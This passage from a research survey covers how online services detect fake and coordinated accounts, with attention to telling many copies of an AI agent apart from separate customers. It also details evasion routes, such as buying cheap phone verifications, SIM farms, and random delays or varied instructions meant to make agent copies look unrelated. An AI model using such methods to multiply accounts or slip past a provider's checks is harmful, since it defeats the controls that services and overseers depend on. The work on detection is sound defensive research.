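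EvilCohort did much worse on another service. In *Characterizing and Detecting Malicious Accounts in Privacy-Centric Mobile Social Networks* (2019), Xia, Liu and colleagues tested it on WLink, their pseudonym for a messaging network with over a billion users. It found only 35% of the malicious accounts there, because they tended not to form communities. The researchers' own system, which learned from labeled examples of friend requests, found 98.4%. Whether EvilCohort would catch copies of an AI agent could depend on how they use addresses. A thousand copies that take turns on a shared pool of addresses would resemble the botnets, but EvilCohort's first step would filter out copies that each keep to one address and one account.

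WeChat's system for new registrations, described earlier, can detect fake accounts before they do anything. Yuan and colleagues designed it because older methods relied on content, behavior or friendships, which build up only after fake accounts have had time to do harm.

The system's precision of 96% is high partly because so many WeChat registrations are fake. If it caught every fake account, its 16,000 errors per million registrations would all be false positives among about 616,000 legitimate users, a rate of 2.6%. On a service where 1% of registrations were fake, the same false-positive rate would produce about 25,700 false positives for every 10,000 fakes, and only 28% of the flagged accounts would be fake. A cloud provider with mostly honest applicants would have to set a much stricter threshold, or use the result only to decide whom to ask for more evidence.

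### The price of separate phone numbers

How well the account graph works depends partly on what it costs to give each account its own identifiers. Phone numbers have the best price data. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Sellers of these verifications receive the code on a number they control and pass it to the buyer.

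Verification prices vary more by country than by platform. The University of Cambridge reports an average of $0.08 in Russia and $3.24 in Australia. By platform, the global averages are $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.11 for LinkedIn and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Telegram and WhatsApp show other users the phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. If a service accepts numbers from any country, an operator can buy them in the cheapest one. At the Russian average, a thousand verifications would cost about $80.

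Failed verifications raise the real price of a working account. If the two suppliers that the Cambridge researchers tested both charged the American average per attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the one with a 21% success rate and at most $0.29 from the other. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Companies can buy virtual numbers cheaply and in bulk over the internet, but these often carry a label that identifies their source, and many platforms block them. A number from a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

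Physical SIM cards need hardware, which police can find. In October 2025, police in Latvia carried out most of an operation called SIMCARTEL against a service that rented phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries. The news site CyberScoop, citing Europol's announcement, reported that they seized 1,200 SIM boxes, which each hold many cards, and 40,000 active SIM cards. Europol said customers had created more than 49 million accounts through the service. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and more than 3,000 victims of the fraud network.

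Those totals come to about 1,225 accounts for each active card. The true ratio was probably lower, since a service like this would replace its cards over time. But even 1,225 accounts, spread evenly over the 500 platforms in the Cambridge index, would be only two or three per platform, so a card might never reach a cap like OpenAI's three verifications per number. One of the Cambridge researchers says sellers work this way, recovering the cost of a card on popular apps, then profiting from hundreds of smaller ones.

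Platforms could see the pattern by pooling their records, but mobile operators are better placed because they know where each card connects. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, reports that data from the British operator VodafoneThree helped the National Crime Agency locate and disrupt SIM farms. Seizures haven't ended the trade. Less than a year after SIMCARTEL, police searching addresses in Riga found another 150 SIM boxes with about 4,450 active cards, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026).

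### What AI makes easier to multiply

Identifiers differ in what an operator needs in order to get one more:

| Identifier | What another one requires | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name and profile | Text and pictures | Large: convincing ones cost almost nothing |
| Browser profile | Different software settings | Small: these were already cheap |
| Phone number | A SIM card or a rented number | Small: someone still has to supply it |
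| Document and face | A government's document and a matching person | Large for pictures, smaller for physical originals |
| Established card or bank account | A bank's identity check and months of history | Indirect: a forged document may help to open one |

An inexpensive browser profile can still fail to disguise an agent. Wang found that some agents had distinctive fingerprints because their makers had customized the properties that the browser reports. A combination of settings that no real device has is rare, so by the formula above, a match on it is more informative.

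AI has weakened text-based checks the most. University of Cambridge researchers say that bots can now adapt their messages to seem more human, and cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. A well-written profile or a plausible exchange of messages is therefore weak evidence that a separate person runs the account.

The same applies to an uploaded picture of a passport or a face, since image models can produce both. This is a reason for OpenAI to require an original, physical document and for Anthropic to refuse scans and photocopies, though people forged scans long before AI. A live photo is harder to fake than a stored one, but the service still receives only a stream of images, so the check depends on how well it can recognize generated video.

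Phone numbers have remained a more effective check. People in Riga kept 4,450 SIM cards running in 2026, which would have been unnecessary if AI could replace them. But most operators can afford a thousand cards, so a phone check adds a small cost to each account and gives little assurance that the accounts belong to different people.

Bank cards are probably the strongest of the common identifiers. Xia and colleagues rate the number of bank cards linked to an account as hard to manipulate, because banks verify their customers and every extra card increases the chance of exposing the attacker's real identity. They base this on how banks work and give no prices. The argument is weaker for prepaid and virtual cards, which may explain why Google Cloud sometimes refuses them, and for stolen cards, which expose the victim's identity instead of the attacker's.

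## Finding groups of accounts that act in step

Searching for synchronized behavior can link accounts that share no identifier. Even if an operator buys a separate device, phone number and card for every account, a thousand accounts that exist to follow the same people, install the same app or rent the same servers will leave many of the same actions in the service's logs at nearly the same times.

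### From a log of actions to a group

In most methods, the service lists each account's actions as pairs of a target and a time, such as a server started in Tokyo at 9:20. It then measures how similar the accounts' lists are, links any two accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and extracts groups with many links between their members.

A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of actions two accounts share divided by the number of different actions they have between them:

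J(A, B) = matches / (A's actions + B's actions − matches)

It runs from 0, when the accounts have nothing in common, to 1, when their lists are identical. Suppose the cloud provider counts two actions as a match if they have the same target and happened within an hour of each other, and four new customers spend a day like this:

| Account | Claims trial credit | Starts Tokyo server | Opens storage | Starts Dublin server | Other |
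|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:05 | 9:20 | 9:50 | | |
| B | 9:10 | 9:30 | 10:15 | 10:40 | |
| C | 9:15 | 15:00 | | | Support page, 16:10 |
| D | | 9:45 | 10:20 | 10:50 | Billing page, 11:05 |

A and B match on three actions, so their similarity is 3 / (3 + 4 − 3) = 0.75. For B and D it is 0.6, for A and D it is 0.4, and C's similarity to any other account is at most 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the provider links A to B and B to D. This puts all three in one group, even though the similarity between A and D is below the threshold. Grouping accounts through intermediaries like this is called single-linkage clustering. It can keep copies in the same group when their behavior diverges, but one accidental link is enough to add an unrelated account.

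### CopyCatch

Facebook was using this kind of comparison by 2013 to find fake Likes. People who sell Likes have a limited supply of accounts, so they use the same ones for many customers' Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that searches for this pattern. Its input is a list of which user liked which Page and when, with nothing about profiles or content.

CopyCatch treats a group of at least n users as suspicious if they all liked the same m Pages and their Likes for each Page fell within a set time window. Each Page has its own window, so accounts that liked one Page together in January and another in July still match on both. A looser version of the rule lets a user miss some of the Pages.

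Checking every possible group would take too long, so CopyCatch starts from Likes chosen at random. For each one, it gathers users who liked the same Page at about the same time and looks for other Pages that many of them liked within a short time of each other. It then adjusts the set of Pages and the time windows over several rounds to include more users. It can run thousands of these searches in parallel, and Facebook tested it on up to 10.4 billion Likes.

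The rule works like a velocity check on a whole group. Beutel and colleagues give an example with limits of 20 users, 5 Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose an attacker with 1,000 accounts wants every account to like 100 Pages, or 100,000 Likes in all. If the attacker simply uses as many accounts as possible on each Page in turn, the rule allows

(m − 1) × accounts + (n − 1) × Pages − (n − 1) × (m − 1) = 5,824

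Each Page can gain some Likes at once, but fewer than 20 a week after that. A cleverer attacker might manage more, but finding the maximum is an unsolved mathematical problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951.

In February 2013, investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught, and found deceit behind all of them. The sample is small enough to be consistent with an error rate as high as 13%. Only five of the groups came from fake accounts, while thirteen came from malicious browser extensions and the rest from other malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Comparing behavior can therefore catch hijacked accounts, whose owners would have passed any identity check at sign-up. Facebook did not publish how many accounts CopyCatch caught.

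### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to actions that accounts can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint", something that is hard for the attacker to vary. The constraint is the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the target of the action for Likes, follows and app installations.

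Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happened within a set period of each other, such as an hour. SynchroTrap calculates Jaccard similarities between accounts over a longer period, such as a week, discards pairs below a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a cluster. It compares only accounts that share a constraint, because comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of users would be impractical.

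Facebook's security team set a minimum cluster size of 200 accounts, above which almost every account turned out to be malicious. The team also checked random samples of the accounts caught in August 2013 to measure precision, the share of flagged accounts that really were malicious:

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Precision | Missed by Facebook's other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
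| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

Facebook's existing defenses for three of these activities had missed between 76% and 98% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found. This is the best evidence from a working service that comparing behavior catches accounts that other checks let through.

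But SynchroTrap was slow. It compared accounts daily and grouped them about once a week, in a job that could take 15 hours, so an operator who needed accounts for one afternoon would have finished before it detected them. Detection also didn't always end the abuse. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again after someone passed the CAPTCHA or text-message challenge that followed the first detection.

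Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one constraint without being grouped, however many the attacker owns. The limit is too high to be useful in practice. With one-hour periods over a week, it is about 2 × 10^49 accounts.

### Registration clusters at LinkedIn

Both Facebook systems have to wait for accounts to act, but LinkedIn's method can work soon after registration, using the information on the form. The method, described in *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*, groups accounts that registered from the same IP address on the same date. Offices and universities produce such groups too, so the important step is deciding which groups are fake. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), the outline of a LinkedIn talk, describes the same two steps of clustering accounts and then scoring the clusters.

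The scoring model looks for patterns inside a group, such as email addresses that all arrange letters and digits in the same way. It also compares the group with LinkedIn's whole user base, for example to check whether all the names are rare. The model had an AUC of 0.98 on data held back from training and 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random fake case above a random genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. By publication, the model had found more than 250,000 fake accounts.

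AI agents could weaken both steps. AI-written names and job histories may lack the patterns that the scoring model detects, although copies of one agent may share other patterns. If every copy registers from its own address, there is no group to score.

### Groups that act only loosely together

Accounts run by one operator may share few targets. *FraudTrap* (Ban, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed just 20 customers, with a different subset of the accounts following each customer. Two of these accounts picked at random might have no customers in common. Fake accounts can also act on ordinary targets as camouflage, which makes them less similar to one another.

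FraudTrap therefore compares the targets instead of the accounts. Customers of the same seller get their followers from the same pool of accounts, so their follower lists overlap more than those of unrelated users. Camouflage doesn't affect this measure, because the customers' follower lists stay the same when a fake account also follows a celebrity.

In one worked example, 100 fake accounts each act on 30 of 50 targets. If the number of accounts doubles but the total number of actions stays the same, the density of links between accounts and targets falls from 0.134 to 0.049, and the average similarity between targets falls from 0.506 to 0.251. Unrelated targets have a similarity close to zero, so 0.251 still stands out.

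Ban and colleagues tested FraudTrap by planting 200 fake reviewers and 50 fraudulent products in real Amazon review data. Even when each fake reviewer reviewed only a tenth of those products, FraudTrap had an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, with recall, the share of the fraud that a method finds. A perfect score is 1. In the same test, the accuracy of an earlier method, FRAUDAR, fell sharply as the fake reviewers had fewer products in common.

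Hooi, Shin and colleagues report in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* that FRAUDAR found a group of more than 4,000 accounts in real Twitter data containing 1.47 billion follower links. Most of the accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

Comparing accounts' targets is useful for detecting fake followers and reviews, because customers pay to be followed or reviewed. It would help a cloud provider less, because agent copies that rent servers for their operator have no such customers. The provider would have to rely more on which services the accounts use and when.

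### How often strangers match by chance

Some accounts will behave alike by accident. Suppose each account makes 20 different choices out of 10,000, where a choice is a combination of target and hour, and all choices are equally likely. The probability that two independent accounts share exactly k choices is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the probabilities for five or more gives about 2.8 in 10 billion. That looks like conclusive evidence against any pair that matches, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so about 140 pairs will match by accident. A provider that closed every matching account would close about 280 innocent ones.

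As with matching device fingerprints, larger groups are much stronger evidence than pairs. The expected number of trios that all share the same five choices by chance is about 0.0000009. Single-linkage clustering also groups accounts that form a chain, in which the middle account shares five choices with one neighbor and a different five with the other. A chain of three would appear by chance only about once in 25 datasets of this size. Under these assumptions, a cluster of 200 accounts would not arise by chance.

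The estimate of 140 accidental pairs is weak because it assumes that all choices are equally likely. If each account instead makes ten of its 20 choices among 100 popular ones, the probability that two accounts share five or more rises to about 1 in 1,300, and the number of accidental pairs rises to about 375 million. Each account then matches about 750 others, and single-linkage clustering would merge practically all of the million accounts into one group.

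### Better estimates of chance

Much of the recent work tries to replace the equal-choices assumption with a more realistic null model, a simulation of what the accounts would have done if they had acted independently. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, randomly reassign hashtags, links and reposts among accounts while roughly preserving each account's activity and each item's popularity. The p-value of a pair is the share of simulated pairs that are at least as similar as the real one.

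This test can distinguish between pairs of accounts that a fixed similarity threshold would treat alike. In data from a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, on a scale that gives rare hashtags more weight. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier one, because accounts that use hundreds of hashtags will share many of them anyway.

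The method ranks accounts by multiplying p-values across kinds of action and across partners. On nine state-linked campaigns, its average AUC was about 0.75. It separated one Venezuelan campaign almost perfectly but scored 0.34 on one Iranian campaign, where it tended to rank ordinary users as more suspicious than the campaign's accounts.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, did the same for timing. They applied four null models to 26 known influence operations and seven kinds of action, and assessed whether the operation should be easy to detect in each case. With a null model that ignored almost all ordinary timing habits, 84% of cases counted as easy to detect, compared with only 36% when the model allowed for people reacting to the same popular item at the same time.

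They also worked out how strong the synchrony has to be to reveal a group of k accounts among n. They define a pair's signal as −ln(p) − 1, where p is its p-value, so independent pairs average zero. For groups of up to about √(2n) accounts, the practical methods they analyze need the average signal within the group to exceed

√n / (k − 1)

Among a million accounts, a group of 1,000 can be detected when its signal reaches about 1.0. At that level, the typical p-value for a pair is 0.14, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts, so no single pair has to look remarkable. A group of 100 needs a signal of about 10.1, or a typical p-value of 0.000015. Testing every possible group of 100 would in theory work with a signal of only about 0.6, but no computer could finish that many tests.

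The formula assumes that all members of the group behave alike and that the pairs' scores are independent. Copies of one agent probably fit the first assumption better than a human campaign does. The independence assumption is false for any group, because pairs that share an account have correlated scores.

In theory, combining M independent kinds of action with equal signals should reduce the signal needed by a further factor of √M, so four kinds would halve it. The real gain was smaller, because a typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two of the seven kinds. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) recommends keeping the kinds of action separate during clustering, because merging them into one network can hide groups that coordinate in only some of them.

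### Real people who act together

A good null model can rule out coincidence, but people who act alike may have a common cause. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, list as examples fans who spontaneously support their idol, activists, and people who copy a viral trend. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit coordinated purchases of GameStop shares. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized mass ticket reservations for a Donald Trump rally that they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its rules on coordinated inauthentic behavior, since they did not use fake accounts or mislead its users.

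Synchronized posting alone can't establish whether a group of accounts is fraudulent. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used it to find several groups of accounts. TikTok later suspended one group. Another appeared to be a marketing campaign, and a third promoted what it said were donations for families in Gaza, sometimes with the same PayPal link on several accounts.

This is also why a tightly connected group is weak evidence by itself. Iannucci and colleagues found such groups in nearly every dataset, whether or not they were the influence operation. In six cases where the theory predicted that detection was impossible, two search methods still returned a significantly dense group every time, but neither was better at finding the operation's accounts than picking accounts at random.

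For the cloud provider, the hardest case might be a class following a tutorial. Thirty students who start the same servers in the same order within the same hour could have Jaccard similarities close to 1. SynchroTrap's minimum of 200 accounts would exclude the class, but it would also exclude an operator with 150 copies, and it wouldn't help 5,000 people taking a live online course. Mannocci and colleagues treat finding a group and identifying who is behind it as separate tasks. A provider could do the same by asking the group's members for more evidence before closing any accounts.

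### Accounts that never enter the data

Nobody knows what share of coordinated accounts these methods find. SynchroTrap's 99% precision comes from inspecting accounts it had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for whether an individual Like is honest. They ran CopyCatch 20 times and found mostly the same users in the later runs, which suggests that it had found most of the groups matching its definition of fraud. The runs could not have found groups outside that definition.

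Researchers can measure recall by planting fake groups in real data, as in the FraudTrap test, but only for the kinds of attack they thought to plant. The influence operations are real, but their labels come from the platforms, so the data contain only operations a platform had already caught.

Iannucci and colleagues found indirect evidence that this matters. The crudest null models, which treat almost any shared timing as suspicious, were the best at recovering the labeled accounts. The timing of those accounts evidently didn't blend in with that of ordinary users. The labels may be missing operations that hide better, or the researchers who built the datasets may have sampled ordinary accounts in a way that made them easy to tell apart. Even in cases that should have been easy, the main method typically found only about a third of the operation's accounts.

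Another gap is accounts with too little activity to compare. Silva and colleagues could therefore analyze only 227 of the 2,519 accounts in one Iranian campaign. An AUC calculated on those 227 doesn't measure how well the method detects the other 91%.

Cao and colleagues suggest using the accounts that SynchroTrap catches to train faster classifiers. Because those accounts come from large, active groups, the classifiers could also miss the small or quiet groups that SynchroTrap misses.

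## Traces that copies of an AI agent share

A new account may have too little activity for a service to compare with that of other accounts. But the way the sign-up form was filled in can already reveal that software was typing, and copies of one agent will usually fill it in the same way. In 2026, three groups of researchers measured how distinctive these habits are.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking

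Wang compared seven browsing agents with people on a website that recorded every keystroke, scroll and click. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided between booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions. Wang trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions, then used it to identify whether a person or a particular agent had produced each of the rest.

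The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the seven agents and the people. The last column gives the results when the classifier had never seen one of the three tasks:

| Information used | All tasks seen in training | One task left out |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Browser fingerprints were the worst at telling agents apart because when agents shared a fingerprint, the classifier attributed every session with it to one agent. Typing separated the agents much better. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas Agent and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled each field in one step. Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern pressed keys, averaging 1.4, 5.3 and 9.5 milliseconds between keystrokes, respectively. People typed far more slowly and less evenly. Their pointers also moved across the screen between clicks,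 whereas every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target.

Some of these habits come from the harness's code. When Skyvern enters more than 20 characters, it inserts all but the last 20 at once and then types those 20 one by one. Every copy running the same version does this, whatever the account or task. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut, a combination few people would produce.

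The lower scores on unfamiliar tasks matter for the cloud provider, because nobody trained these classifiers on its sign-up form. The provider would probably have to run the agents through the form and record what they do. It would also need time to observe each visitor. The classifier that used both kinds of information took about a minute to approach its best score. The one that used only behavior took about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then.

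The perfect score in the table is also weaker evidence of accuracy on people than on agents. Only about 109 of the test sessions came from people, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on that many. On a service with a million genuine sign-ups, that error rate would mean 27,000 false positives.

Wang also tested the free version of Cloudflare's bot protection, which fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognized the agent because Manus identifies itself. The test shows that detection based on self-identification misses most agents, but it doesn't show how many Cloudflare's paid products would detect.

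### What the server sees before anyone types

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added information from the network connection. They sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each, and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. Classifiers that used only the encryption settings had an F1 score of 0.74. The scores were 0.79 for HTTP headers, 0.85 for request timing and 1.00 for behavior on the page.

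Network information is less distinctive, but it is available sooner. The combined classifier's F1 score was already above 0.6 after three requests, mostly because of the headers and encryption settings. But Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections, and a classifier that used only headers or encryption settings never correctly identified Gemini. Mouse movements and keystrokes did separate the three agents.

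Copies can also skip the same things. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page of the test in all 30 runs, which Kang and colleagues attribute to these agents listing the pages before they start. On another page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and no agents except AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. If copies are this consistent on a sign-up form, a thousand of them might all miss the same optional field.

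People were probably too easy to recognize as a group in this experiment, because all the participants used the researchers' own laptop to protect their privacy, and some of what set them apart may have come from that machine. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the source computer, the F1 score for recognizing people by their encryption settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the score for recognizing them by their behavior stayed at 1.00.

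### Separating the model from the harness

Three of the agents in that experiment, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The classifier still told them apart, so the harness alone can produce a distinctive trace. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse in *Known By Their Actions* by running 14 models in one harness, Midscene.js. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script on the page recorded its actions and their timing.

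The classifier identified the most recognizable model with an F1 score of 0.96. The average F1 score across all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Pauses between actions were the most informative feature. More capable models were no easier or harder to identify.

Lugoloobi and colleagues present this as a risk to people who use agents, because a malicious website could choose an attack to suit the visiting model. A fraud team could use the same measurements, but only for harnesses it has already recorded. The researchers repeated the test with six models and a second harness, Browser Use. Guessing would score 0.17:

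| Training data | Tested on Midscene.js | Tested on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.78 |

The trace therefore depends on the combination of model and harness, and also on the website. A classifier trained on Wikipedia sessions scored only 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

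A large provider could easily update such a classifier whenever a popular agent changes. Retraining it on all 14 models took about three seconds. Collecting the sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in model fees.

Retraining also limits how much an operator gains by disguising the timing. Random delays between actions sharply reduced the score of a classifier that had never seen them, but the score largely recovered after the classifier trained on delayed sessions. The delays had not changed where the agents clicked or which keys they pressed, and the retrained classifier relied more on these.

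Models missing from the training data are harder for the classifier to handle. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could flag that model's sessions as unfamiliar. For most models the AUC was above 0.6. For Seed-2.0-Lite, which had been the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, the AUC fell as low as 0.38, worse than guessing. When a new agent appears, a provider might do better to look for sign-ups that resemble one another than to try to identify the agent.

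### Agent type and operator

All of these classifiers recognize a type of agent, not its operator. Two strangers who run the same model in the same harness will look alike, and one person who uses two harnesses may look like two people. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their system would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as one. Methods that observe agents from elsewhere on the network also recognize the agent rather than its operator. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified 50 agents from the encrypted traffic between users and their agents, with an F1 score of 0.87.

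The traces differ in how much they reveal about the operator:

| Trace | What mainly determines it | Who else is likely to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting, typing speed, pointer jumps | Harness | Anyone using the same agent software |
| Pauses between actions, choice of links | Model and harness together | Anyone using the same combination |
| Encryption settings, screen size | Machine and browser | Anyone on a similar machine |
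| Order of steps, style of a profile | Instructions and model | Anyone using the same instructions |
| Card or phone number | Operator | Usually few people |

If one new account in 50 uses a particular agent, the earlier formula for shared identifiers gives log2(50), or about 5.6 bits, of evidence that two accounts using it are linked. The provider in the earlier example required 15 bits before it linked two accounts, so it would also need other evidence, such as a shared card, a distinctive instruction or close timing.

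Close timing between two accounts is weak evidence, like other matches between pairs. If 2,000 unrelated customers signed up with this agent over a day, about 2,800 pairs would sign up within a minute of each other by chance. A thousand signups in the same minute would almost certainly have a common cause, but the cause could be innocent, such as a scheduled task that many customers share.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to link accounts on Moltbook, where every account might be automated. Four accounts posted 131,399 comments, 32% of the total. They typically commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, but when more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 76% of the gaps were under a minute.

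Those gaps are far too short for independent accounts. If each account's delay followed an exponential distribution with an average of 12 minutes, the median gap between two accounts would be about 8.3 minutes, and only 8% of gaps would be under a minute. Li concludes that one person controlled all four.

The comments varied more in wording than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.16 compared with 0.26, which Li says counts against a single operator. Alternatively, Li suggests, whoever ran the accounts may have deliberately varied the instructions. The timing evidence seems stronger, because a single script can produce varied text, but four unconnected scripts would rarely keep to a 12-second gap.

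Li also mentions batches of accounts with numbered names, such as MoltBot_1, MoltBot_2 and MoltBot_3. These names suggest that someone registered the accounts together, no matter which model writes their posts.

### What copies write and choose

An agent filling in a sign-up form may also have to invent some answers, such as a company name or a project description. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8.

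Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same nine-word motto for a social media page. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in product descriptions for a range of phone cases, and such descriptions are fairly close to what a business customer might write on a form.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 is too low a threshold because answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Depending on how the researchers defined a different idea, 20% to 32% of pairs of such answers had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

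They also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so responses on most of the other topics were less alike. Still, the models came from three companies, so an operator who mixes models may not get much variety.

A shared answer, like a shared device fingerprint, is good evidence only if it is rare among other applicants. Many people would also compare time to a river. Comparing it to a pickpocket, which 16.4% of the responses did, is probably much less common among people and would be better evidence of a model. Neither study collected human answers, so this difference is still a guess.

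Mistakes can reveal copies better than correct answers can, because honest applicants mostly give correct answers too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models in its test got wrong. The paper estimates that if the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.

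Some models that appear unrelated make almost identical mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the models. If copies misread a field on a form this consistently, the provider could search for that error.

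Passwords may carry a similar pattern. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) found that each language model it tested had its own way of building passwords. Three older models, Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon, produced weaker ones, probably because they reused predictable patterns. A well-run service stores passwords in a scrambled form that prevents comparison between accounts, so it could look for such patterns only when someone sets a password.

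### Why random sampling leaves copies alike

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so it might seem that copies should act independently. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. Two copies make separate draws, but they draw from the same probabilities. If option i has probability p_i, the chance that two copies choose the same option is

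P(match) = the sum of p_i² over all options

In the test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 85.1% of the responses that settled on one metaphor used the river. Two of those responses picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. If the responses had been spread evenly across 20 metaphors, two would have matched 5% of the time.

Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose less likely words more often. Jiang and colleagues raised it from 1.0 to 2.0 and added a filter, min-p, that removes words with very low probabilities. Even then, 61% of pairs of responses had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p doesn't increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Either way, a higher temperature makes the copies' choices more varied but doesn't give each copy its own preferences.

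Randomness helps individual copies avoid a check. Suppose 30% of the thousand copies invent a company name in a style that only one ordinary applicant in 10,000 would use. Among 100,000 ordinary applicants, the provider would expect about ten such names, but it would find 310. It could be fairly confident that almost all of them came from the group, but the check would miss the 700 copies that chose another style.

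Those 700 still have to fill in the rest of the form. If the copies had five habits like this one, each appearing independently in 30% of them, about 832 of the thousand would show at least one. The provider could find those copies with about 50 false positives. This estimate assumes that ordinary applicants aren't using the same agent and that the provider knows which five habits to look for, although an unexpected jump from ten names to 310 would help it identify a habit.

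### What different instructions change

Instructions affect variety more than temperature does because they change the probabilities themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request reliably increased the variety of the answers. An operator could therefore make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, which may have happened with the four Moltbook accounts.

But changing the instructions does not remove a model's traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with four models by replacing a loosely worded shopping request with a fixed procedure. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the original request fell from 0.92 to 0.44 when the instructions changed. After training on sessions with the new instructions, it scored 0.96, so the models were at least as easy to tell apart as before. A classifier trained on both versions scored 0.89 on the original and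 0.91 on the new one.

Harnesses also limit what instructions can change. In the forum task, Wang told the agents to type with keystrokes instead of pasting. Only Claude switched methods in response, and it typed with less than a millisecond between keys, far faster than any person.

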